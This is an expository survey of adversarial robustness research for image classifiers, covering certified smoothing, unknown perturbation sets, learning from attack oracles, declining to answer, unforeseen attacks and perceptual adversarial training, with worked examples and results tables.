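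Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to an image many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the winning class gets a share p<sub>A</sub> of the votes and the runner-up gets p<sub>B</sub>. Then the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

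$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left.

The proof relies on the overlap between two distributions of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the changed image. If the change is small compared with σ, the distributions overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that a change of length d can reduce the winner's share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>), the radius the formula gives when p<sub>B</sub> = 1 − p<sub>A</sub>.

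For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and 75% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", with the rest going to one other class. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.674, or about 0.34. If 99% of the copies were labelled "cat", the radius would be about 1.16.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, allowing a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

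The L2 ball in this result comes from the mathematics of Gaussian noise, not from an assumption about attackers. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the vote shares are all we know about the classifier, Gaussian noise certifies an L2 ball and nothing larger. The best-known method for certifying large models therefore produced guarantees in the norm that Goodfellow advised against. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes.

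Certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, reports better results than earlier methods on nearly every measure. The exception is CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, where an older model, AOL, is still ahead with 49.0% certified accuracy, though it classifies only 71.6% of clean images correctly.

### What a certificate leaves open

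Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object to how researchers describe these guarantees. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is only true if the model's original answer was right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it "dog", the nearest input with a different answer may be a picture of a cat that the model labels correctly.

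They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and answers at random, naming the same class 75% of the time. With σ at 0.5 and the remaining votes going to one other class, smoothing gives every picture a certified radius of 0.34, the same as for the cat above. These certificates are all valid because the majority answer never changes, but if there are ten equally common classes, that answer is wrong nine times out of ten.

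Defenders of certification know this. Brau and colleagues say that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, since checking correctness would require the true label. The usual score, certified accuracy, therefore counts a test image only if the model classifies it correctly and the certificate reaches the chosen radius. The constant classifier would score 10%. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius ε, provided that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that no change of up to ε alters a true label. But computing certified accuracy requires labels, and after deployment a certificate comes with a single unlabelled input, so it shows only that the prediction is stable.

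Mangal and colleagues propose a model that answers only when it can certify a radius of at least ε. They prove that any input it answers "is not an adversarial example", which seems to contradict Cullen and colleagues. The proof assumes that the attacker moved the input by no more than ε. The original input is then within the certified radius of the one the model received, so the model gives both the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

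Suppose ε is 0.5, and the model's answer changes from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 0.4 from a photograph of a cat. An attacker who moves 0.5 towards "dog" ends up 0.1 past the boundary, so the model declines to answer. An attacker who moves 1.0 ends up 0.6 past it and receives a valid certificate for "dog", as long as no other boundary is closer and the model can prove it. Both groups are right about the mathematics but disagree about whether a defender may assume that attackers stay within ε. An attacker can also deliberately make the model decline, which Mangal and colleagues acknowledge would make it less useful.

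Converting a certificate from one norm to another can greatly shrink its guarantee. An L2 certificate of radius r on an input of d numbers covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d, which follows from a general result that Cullen and colleagues give for converting between norms. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, √d is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore does not cover brightening every value by one step out of 255, a change with an L2 length of about 1.5.

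Cullen and colleagues worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions, and call the likely result security theatre. They also point out that an attacker can learn from a certificate at least how large a perturbation he needs, so they would show certificates only to trusted users. To the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, they reply that the false confidence could outweigh it. This is plausible, but they offer no study of how users of certified models behave. Their closest comparison is with privacy guarantees, where companies can use a formal promise as advertising. The risk of false confidence also depends on how the guarantee is worded, and a supplier could avoid much of it by stating the norm, the radius and the fact that the model's answer may be wrong.

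### Whether a higher score means more security

The minimal-requirement argument holds for small changes that preserve the true label. A model that gives a different answer after such a change has a defect, whether or not anyone exploits it. But even the leading model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table fails on about a quarter of the test images at 8/255. If robustness in the ball were strictly necessary for safe use, nobody could safely use any of the models on that table. In practice, safe use depends on the rest of the system, such as whether a car can cope with missing a stop sign altogether.

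A larger ball is not necessarily a better requirement. Mangal and colleagues require images of different classes to be at least 2ε apart, where ε is the ball's radius. Goodfellow found an MNIST 4 and 9 only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, so under this condition the L2 radius can't exceed about 1.41 on that dataset. Even a smaller ball may contain images whose true label differs from the original image's, and a model that gave them the original label would be wrong.

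Larger certified radii also came with lower accuracy in the 2019 ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues. For each radius, they chose the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy. The last column gives the average number of tries that a test set attack would need.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Average tries to find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 3.0 |
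| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 2.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.8 |

A defender who moved from the first row to the last would gain protection against larger L2 changes on a few images, but would also make the model easier to beat for anyone who uploads pictures until one works. Later methods have improved on these figures, but a defender still has to check how much a larger radius reduces ordinary accuracy.

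Raising the score at a fixed radius has a different problem, because a model trained directly on the ball may do well only there. Goodfellow therefore suggested looking for indirect methods, such as label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less confident in its answers. He thought these methods were more likely to help against a range of attacks because they don't optimise for a particular one. A gain from such a method would be better evidence of general robustness than the same gain from adversarial training, but the model would still need testing outside the ball.

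## The case for treating the perturbation set as unknown

To test a model outside the ball, a defender has to choose which perturbations to use, usually before any attack. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, argue that in most realistic settings a defender can't plausibly know exactly which changes an attacker will make. Training a model to resist an unsuitable set of changes can also easily lower its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. One response is to treat the perturbation set as unknown and work out what a defender can still guarantee.

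### What changes when the set is unknown

Let U(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from x. The robust error of a model f is then

$$R_U(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(z)\neq y]\Big],$$

the share of inputs for which the attacker can find at least one version that f gets wrong. A defender who knows U can estimate this number for any model. Without knowing U, he faces a different number for every possible U. More ordinary data won't tell him which one applies, because unaltered examples contain no information about what an attacker can do to them.

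Lechner and colleagues use one definition for different degrees of ignorance about the perturbation set. The defender knows a collection of possible sets that includes the true one, but not which one it is. A learning method succeeds if, whichever set is true, it very probably produces a model whose robust error against that set is close to the lowest that any model in a given class can achieve. If the collection has only one set, this is the usual problem with a known set, and if it contains every possible set, the defender knows nothing about the true one. The defender may also learn about the true set by running an attack procedure, if one is available.

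| What the defender knows | Example |
|---|---|
| The set itself | Changes stay inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 |
| A family that contains the set | Changes stay inside an L2 ball of unknown radius |
| Only what an attack procedure returns | Hired testers hand over inputs that fool the model but give no general description of them |
| Nothing | Strangers may submit anything |

No useful model can be robust to every possible perturbation set. If a model gives more than one answer, some perturbation set lets the attacker replace each correctly labelled input with one that gets a different answer, so the model is always wrong against that set. Only a model that gives the same answer to every input avoids this.

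### Average or worst case

A defender who can list the possible attacks may still not know which one he will face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A classifies 60% of images correctly under attack 1 and 10% under attack 2, while model B classifies 40% correctly under either. If attack 1 has probability p, A has the higher expected accuracy when

$$60p+10(1-p)>40, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>0.6.$$

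A defender who compares the models by their accuracy under the worst attack always prefers B, because its worst-case accuracy is 40% and the other model's is 10%. More testing can't settle the choice, because both defenders already agree on all four accuracy figures.

The average requires a value for p, but an attacker who learns that the defender deployed A will switch to attack 2 if he can. A p of 0.6 or more therefore makes sense only if something stops most attackers from switching, such as the resources attack 2 requires. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it depends on which attacks are on the list. If the defender adds one attack that defeats every model, all models tie at zero and the rule no longer helps him choose.

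Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, also define a stricter worst case, in which the attacker picks the best attack separately for each image. B's two scores of 40% may come from different images. If B classifies no image correctly under both attacks, it gets nothing right against such an attacker, and A could do better. The defender therefore has to test both attacks on each image. An attacker may also apply several changes to the same image in sequence. Dai, Xiang and colleagues think these two stricter measures are more realistic for security-critical systems, where an attacker would keep exploiting any weakness he finds.

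### When the defender knows the family

In the mildest case, the defender is uncertain only about the size of the perturbation. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one CIFAR-10 network that takes the assumed size as an extra setting, with sizes drawn uniformly during training. In the tests, this setting stays fixed while the true size varies, as if the defender did not know it. For every setting, the network had higher average accuracy than a model adversarially trained for that size alone. Because these are averages, a defender concerned with the worst case would need to check the accuracy at each size.

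Lechner and colleagues study what can be proved about such families. They call a family totally ordered if, for any two of its members, one is at least as demanding as the other for every model in the class. L2 balls of different radii form such a family, because if a model's answer changes within one ball, it also changes within any larger ball around the same input.

If some model in the class is perfectly robust to the true perturbation set, the defender can learn without knowing the set's radius. The defender finds the largest radius at which some model classifies every training example robustly, and uses that model. This radius is at least as large as the true one, because the perfectly robust model classifies every training example robustly at the true radius. A model that is robust at one radius is also robust at any smaller one. If each radius can be written in k bits, a binary search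 finds the largest workable one in about k rounds of training.

Without a perfectly robust model, this method can fail. In an invented example, two equally common inputs lie on a line, 0 with the label "yes" and 2 with the label "no". The attacker can move an input by at most 0.5 or at most 2.5, and the defender doesn't know which limit applies. If the limit is 0.5, a model that switches from "yes" to "no" at 1 is always right. If the limit is 2.5, the attacker can turn either input into the other, so no model can do better than giving both the same answer and getting one right. The model that switches at 1 then gets neither right. A model that is best for one limit is therefore 50 percentage points below the best for the other, and the defender can't learn the limit from unaltered examples. Lechner and colleagues prove that failures of this kind occur even with a totally ordered family and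 a very simple class of models.

### Learning from an attacker

In this example, the defender could resolve the uncertainty by asking someone to attack the model that switches at 1, starting from input 0. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study defenders who have only this kind of information. The paper considers three forms of access.

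| Access to the set | What the defender receives | What he can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect attack oracle | An altered input that fools the model, or confirmation that none exists | Low robust error over the whole unknown set |
| An imperfect attack procedure | Whatever that procedure finds | Low error against that same procedure |
| A live attacker | Each successful attack, with its true label, after it has happened | A limit on the total number of successes |

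How much the defender can learn depends on two measures of the model class's flexibility. The first, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each model in the class answers "yes" up to some cutoff on a line and "no" beyond it. These models can give a single point either label, but they can't answer "no" at one point and "yes" further right, so their VC dimension is 1. Ordinary learning from random examples is possible whenever the VC dimension is finite.

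The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the inputs one at a time, as long as some model in the class fits all the labels. With the cuts, the opponent keeps asking about the point midway between the last known "yes" and the first known "no", and declares each answer wrong. On the real line this can go on forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If there are only n possible cuts, each question halves the remaining options and the dimension is log₂ n, which is 32 for about 4.3 billion cuts.

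Given a perfect oracle, the CycleRobust algorithm uses it to attack the current model on each training example. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds the altered input to its data with the original label and updates the model. It stops after a full pass in which every attack fails. If some model in the class is perfectly robust, an optimal learner makes no more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, so the process must end. With a dimension of 32 and 10,000 training examples, it needs at most 33 passes, or 330,000 attacks. The number of examples needed for low robust error on new inputs also grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension.

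Ordinary adversarial training works similarly, but Montasser and colleagues point out that it had no comparable guarantee, even against later runs of the same attack.

A more elaborate algorithm, RLUA, needs fewer examples but many more attacks. It runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the data, uses the resulting models to obtain the alterations that matter from the oracle, and combines models by majority vote. The number of examples then depends on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension. But the number of attacks grows exponentially in powers of those two dimensions and is still proportional to the Littlestone dimension.

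Montasser and colleagues also prove that this dependence can't be removed entirely. With n possible cuts, any algorithm needs a number of attacks at least proportional to log₂ n, even if it knows the exact distribution of the unaltered inputs. They conclude that learning from a perfect oracle alone is possible only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. When the set is known, a finite VC dimension is enough, as the same three researchers showed in 2019. A defender can therefore learn a cut on the real line when the set is known, but not from the oracle alone.

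Recent theory makes the difference between known and unknown perturbation sets clearer by lowering the bound on how many examples robust learning needs when the set is known. The best earlier bound grew exponentially with the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to linear growth. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, however large or complicated the known set is. These bounds assume that the set is known, so a defender who doesn't know it still has to make up for the missing information.

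The perfect oracle is a very strong assumption. Someone has to build the true perturbation set into it, and it must find every attack that would succeed, while real attack procedures such as PGD sometimes miss one. For these imperfect procedures, Montasser and colleagues keep updating the model until one version survives a long enough run of attacks. They prove that this version will also resist future attacks from the same procedure, though a stronger procedure may still break it.

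Montasser and colleagues' result for live attackers is the most general of the three. If the defender uses an online learner, which updates after each mistake, the number of successful attacks cannot exceed the learner's mistake bound. For the best learner, that bound is the Littlestone dimension of the model class. The result holds for any perturbation set, and the attacker may change methods at any time. It gives a precise form to Goodfellow's view that a model has to keep changing after deployment. But the defender must find out about every successful attack and learn the true label, and the class must contain a model that this attacker can never fool. The bound may also be too large to be useful. For example, the class of linear classifiers on real-valued inputs has infinite Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues also admit that their methods may not be easy to implement.

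Lechner and colleagues study a defender who has an attack oracle and knows a totally ordered family of candidate perturbation sets. They show that a finite VC dimension is again enough, even when no model is perfectly robust. The defender lists every group of training examples that some model can classify robustly for some member of the family, ordered by how demanding that member is. The defender then uses the oracle to search for the point in the list where the members become demanding enough to cover the true set. With m examples there are at most 2<sup>m</sup> groups, so a binary search takes about m steps of at most m attacks each. For 1,000 examples that is up to about a million attacks. However, the defender could never write out a list of 2<sup>1000</sup> groups, and the theory ignores this computation because it counts only examples and attacks.

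A defender who also doesn't know the norm can treat the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity balls as four ordered families. If a perfectly robust model exists, he can train one candidate for each norm and use the oracle to choose among them. Without the oracle, he can fail even with only two families.

### Declining to answer

The defender has another option if the model may decline some inputs. Lechner and colleagues use an example with two inputs, −3 with the label "yes" and 3 with the label "no", and models that cut the number line at one point. Suppose the attacker can move only one of the inputs, by up to 5, and the defender doesn't know which. The cut has to be at 2 or beyond if the attacker can move the first input, and below −2 if he can move the second, so no single cut works in both cases.

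The defender can train one model for each of the two possibilities and answer only when they agree. Both output "yes" at −3 and "no" at 3, so unaltered inputs get the right answer. If the attacker moves an input into the range where the models disagree, the combined model gives no answer. Lechner and colleagues count this as a success, but they count giving no answer on an unaltered input as an error. By this measure, a defender can learn against any union of k ordered families without an oracle if a perfectly robust model exists. The number of examples needed grows roughly with k², so four norms would take about 16 times as many as one.

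They also prove a result for defenders who know nothing about the set. The model declines to answer unless every model in the class that fits the training data gives the same answer. For some classes, the region where these models disagree shrinks in proportion to their error as the training data grow, and the method then works against every possible perturbation set. It still assumes that some model in the class is perfectly robust to the true set. As with certified models that decline, an attacker may exploit the option to decline. This is easier to accept when a person reviews the declined inputs than in a moving car.

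*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not use a perturbation set. The attacker sees the trained model and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The defender sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before deciding which ones to classify.

The model must be able to decline to answer, because otherwise an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. It also needs access to the test inputs. Suppose the task is to learn the interval on a line where the answer is "yes", and every training example is a "no". The interval could lie in any gap between the examples. A model that declined in every gap would reject ordinary inputs too. With access to the test inputs, it can decline only in the gaps that contain suspiciously many of them.

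Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary model. It then searches the class for a second model that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, and declines every input on which the two differ. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such model disagrees with the first on more than a small share ε of the test inputs. The correct labelling rule is assumed to be in the class, and it agrees with the first model on the training data. When the algorithm stops, the first model therefore answers at most a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, because otherwise the correct rule would qualify as a second model and the search would continue. Each round declines more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

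For a class of VC dimension d, with n training and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ both error rates are at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The first rate is the share of submitted inputs that the model answers wrongly. The second is the share of the original inputs, before the attacker altered any, that the model would decline to answer. For intervals, d is 2. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and a 1% chance that the bound fails, both rates are at most 7.6%. If d is 1,000, even a million inputs of each kind give a bound of about 20%.

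The guarantee doesn't limit how many altered inputs the model declines. If the attacker alters 30% of the batch, the model in the interval example might decline up to 37.6% of it. Montasser and colleagues point out that such a model may decline most of an attacker's inputs, whereas theirs always answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that this setting needs more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many examples, but only ten times as many when the training and test inputs come from the same source.

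Rejectron would suit a website that scans its uploaded images once a day, but not a door lock that has to respond at once. It assumes that the correct labels follow the same rule in training and testing, so it would fail if the law on illegal images changed. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it when the training data under-represent a group of people, because the model could decline to classify members of that group more often. In tests on handwritten letters, a related algorithm kept its accuracy high, and the inputs it declined were mostly repeated mistakes that a simulated spammer had submitted.

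### Training on one set and meeting a larger one

A defender who uses adversarial training must train against some set of perturbations, even if he expects to meet others. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls this set the source threat model, S. The target threat model, T, is the set that the deployed model faces. The paper calls an attack unforeseen if T strictly contains S. If T lies inside S, the attacker is weaker than the defender assumed, and robustness to S is enough.

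They measure how much worse a model f does after deployment than in training by its generalisation gap:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

L is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst change allowed, and the hat marks an average over the training examples. The first bracket is the added loss from facing a larger perturbation set, and it would remain even with unlimited data. The second bracket compares the loss on new inputs with the loss on training inputs under the same attack, and more training data can shrink it.

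To bound it, Dai and colleagues split the model into a part h, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier g, which reads them. They define the variation of the features over a set N as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2,$$

the average distance between the two most different lists of features that an attacker can produce from the same image. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both lie in T, so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T). If g stretches distances by at most σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output, then

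$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The defender doesn't know T, so he can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function, an increasing function of the variation over S that bounds the variation over T and goes to zero when the variation over S does. This is easy to find for linear features and L2 balls, because the variation is twice the radius times the greatest factor by which the features stretch a distance, so doubling the radius doubles the variation. They prove that a linear expansion function also exists when an attacker adds a second Lp ball, provided the features are linear and don't stretch some directions much more than others.

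If the defender trains only on unaltered images, no such function exists in general. S then contains only the original image, so the variation over S is zero for every model, even those whose features change wildly outside S. This is an extreme case of a general limit: all the guarantees discussed here need some link between what the defender knows and the perturbations the model will face. That link can be a promise that the true set belongs to a family, an attacker who works within the true set, or a look at the test inputs themselves. Dai and colleagues rely on an expansion function but have not proved that one exists for neural networks. When they measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each source, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the results. This is encouraging, but it covers only L2 and L-infinity sets on CIFAR-10.

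The bound suggests a way of training. To the usual adversarial loss, Dai and colleagues add a penalty for variation over S, which the defender does know:

$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

The number λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. For Lp balls, PGD estimates the penalty by altering two copies of an image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h is the whole network and g leaves its output unchanged.

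They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one of the two standard balls, then tested them on larger balls, colour changes and small spatial distortions. The last column below gives accuracy when the attacker can choose any of these for each image.

| Network and source ball | λ | Clean images | Source ball | Spatial distortions or source | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
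| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 1.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 14.72% |

Ordinary adversarial training gave almost no protection against the full range of attacks. The penalty improved that protection in every case without lowering accuracy on the source ball, and the biggest gains were against spatial distortions. However, the first network's accuracy against an L2 ball of radius 1 fell slightly, from 24.94% to 24.38%. Even with the penalty, an attacker free to choose among the attacks still succeeded on at least 85% of images.

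The penalty lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points for the first network, 3 for the second and 13 for the third. By the break-even calculation used earlier for logit pairing, it is worthwhile for the first and third networks only if about half of all inputs come from an attacker who can use every attack on the list. For the second network, which was trained on the L2 ball, the figure is about 22%. Very few deployed systems are likely to face so many attacks, though the penalty could be justified at a lower rate where a successful attack is much worse than an ordinary error. The penalty also makes the test set attack easier, reducing the average number of tries against the first network from 5.8 to 3.7.

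The drop in clean accuracy may depend on the source set. When Dai and colleagues added the penalty to training with a perceptual distance, accuracy against all four kinds of attack rose from 2.1% to 24.9% at one radius, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. At a larger radius, both figures rose by about one point.

The defender also has to choose λ, which differs between the networks in the table. If he picked the value that did best against the target attacks, he would be using knowledge he is not supposed to have. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly, and that the penalty slows training.

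*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the focus on a single perturbation type a major drawback, because a learner can't realistically know the type. Learning with tolerance relaxes the problem. The model has to resist one set of perturbations, but is compared with the best any model could do against a somewhat larger set. The defender doesn't need to know exactly where the true set ends, but still needs to know roughly what it looks like.

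### Recovering from a new attack

Dai, Xiang and colleagues doubt that any fixed model will resist every attack people may invent. They cite an earlier benchmark that covered many attack types, where the best defence had 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack. They therefore want defences to be resilient as well as robust, meaning that the defender can quickly update a deployed model when a new attack appears.

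Their definition has four conditions. The model must have low error on clean inputs and on known kinds of attack. Its error on a new kind may be higher, but only up to a second limit. Within a short time after the new attack appears, an updated model must reduce that error to the limit for known attacks. As a hypothetical example, a defender might accept 30% error on known attacks and 60% on new ones, and allow a week to reduce the 60% to 30%.

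These conditions are hard to meet because the defender sees only the inputs that arrive, without their true labels or the original images, and most training methods need at least the labels. An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can submit harmful ones to corrupt it. A model that adapts to one attack may forget how to resist an earlier one, and it has to learn from few examples, although adversarial training usually needs many. Montasser and colleagues avoid the problem of missing labels in their live-attacker result by assuming that the defender learns the true label after each successful attack.

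Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore propose starting with an easier problem, which they call continual adaptive robustness. Here the defender eventually learns how each new attack works, perhaps because a research group publishes it or a company's own security team finds it. The defender can then generate attacks on labelled training data and doesn't have to learn from suspicious inputs. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one is learned, but this is slow. In 2024 the researchers knew of no defence designed for this problem.

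The easier version also starts the time allowed for recovery when the defender learns of the new attack, whereas the full definition starts it when the attacker first has the attack, and so includes the time the defender takes to notice. A model could therefore meet the easier version's deadline even if an attacker had already been using the attack for months.

The value of quick recovery depends on how much harm is done before it happens. A social media filter that lets through a new kind of altered image for a day and then blocks it has prevented most of the harm, but a face-recognition lock that admits one intruder may already have failed at its only important task. Recovery also helps only if attackers reuse their methods, so it does little against someone who can easily invent a new kind of attack each time.

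## The case for specifying a better measure of change

Defenders struggle to recover from an attacker who keeps inventing new kinds of attack, partly because their description of what he could do was too narrow. A more accurate description would leave fewer surprises. Researchers working on better descriptions agree that a defender needs a stated perturbation set, but object mainly to defining it with an Lp norm. They have tried basing the set on human vision, recorded examples of real changes, where the other classes lie in the data, and what attackers in a particular field can do and afford.

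### Distances computed by a neural network

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) starts from the literal meaning of "imperceptible", the set of all altered images that a person can't tell from the original. Measuring how different two images look to people requires asking them, which is too slow for an attack that tries thousands of images. The paper therefore uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance published by Richard Zhang and colleagues in 2018.

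An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and every position in the grid holds a list of numbers, called activations, that respond to patterns such as edges and textures. To compare two images, LPIPS passes both through the same network. It scales the list at each position to length 1, so that only the mix of patterns counts. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large grids don't outweigh small ones, and joins all the results into one long vector, φ(x). The distance between the images is

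$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

The distance is still an L2 norm, but it measures change in patterns rather than in pixels. Zhang's group also weighted the activations to fit human judgements, which Laidlaw and colleagues do not do.

To check the measure, they showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance, computed with the older image classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

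Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball in place of the Lp ball. The difficulty is that nobody can project onto an LPIPS ball in one line of code. The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), instead charges for any distance beyond the limit:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it. The attack adjusts the penalty weight λ until the resulting image lies inside the ball. A faster version used during training skips this search, so some images fall outside. The distance can be computed with a separate network or with the model being trained. If it uses the model being trained, the measure changes as the model learns.

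The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of 1. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, and the recolouring attack shifts its colours. An image counts as correct under "any of the four" only if the model resists all four attacks on it.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Any of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
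| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT used none of the four attacks in training, but it did far better against their combination than L2 or L-infinity training. On ImageNet-100, which contains a tenth of ImageNet's classes, the best PAT model resisted all five test attacks for 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

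The comparison with training on all four attacks is closer. PAT with the model's own network takes a quarter of the time, gains half a point of accuracy on the combined attacks and loses 1.6 points on clean images. The AlexNet version gains more on the combined attacks but loses over 12 points on clean images. By the earlier break-even calculation, the AlexNet version beats an undefended model only if at least about 45% of inputs come from an attacker who can use all four attacks.

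The model had not been trained on these attacks, but most of the altered images were of a kind that its training covered. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA also succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 or spatial attack did, which suggests that the perceptual ball includes most of the changes those attacks make. The L2 and spatial attacks do not include visible changes, such as a sticker on an object. Against LPA, the best model keeps only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT therefore helped most against weaker attacks and left models far from robust within the perceptual ball it was designed for.

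### When the distance is itself attacked

A distance computed by a neural network is itself open to adversarial attack. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked one such distance, LPIPS, in two ways. They first measured the LPIPS distance between an image and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the image as far as they could towards a completely different picture while staying within that distance of the original. With one common network, the result looked very different from the original and was on average about 16 times as far from it in pixel terms as the noisy copy was. They also made changes that people could hardly see but that raised the LPIPS distance to about three times the average between unrelated images.

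A poor distance measure can harm a defender in two ways. If it assigns a small distance to very different images, the ball may contain pictures of something else, and training teaches the model to give them the original label. The ball can also leave out changes that an attacker could make unnoticed, if the measure assigns a large distance to nearly identical images.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023) point out in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that Laidlaw and colleagues left open whether LPIPS withstands imperceptible changes. The human study is a partial answer, because it included images made by LPA, which searches the LPIPS ball for the changes that harm the model most. People noticed the changes in those images about as often as in images from the other attacks at matched strengths. That is some evidence against the first failure at the distances used, but the study could not reveal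 changes that the ball leaves out. An attacker does not have to fool LPIPS after deployment, because a PAT model uses it only in training.

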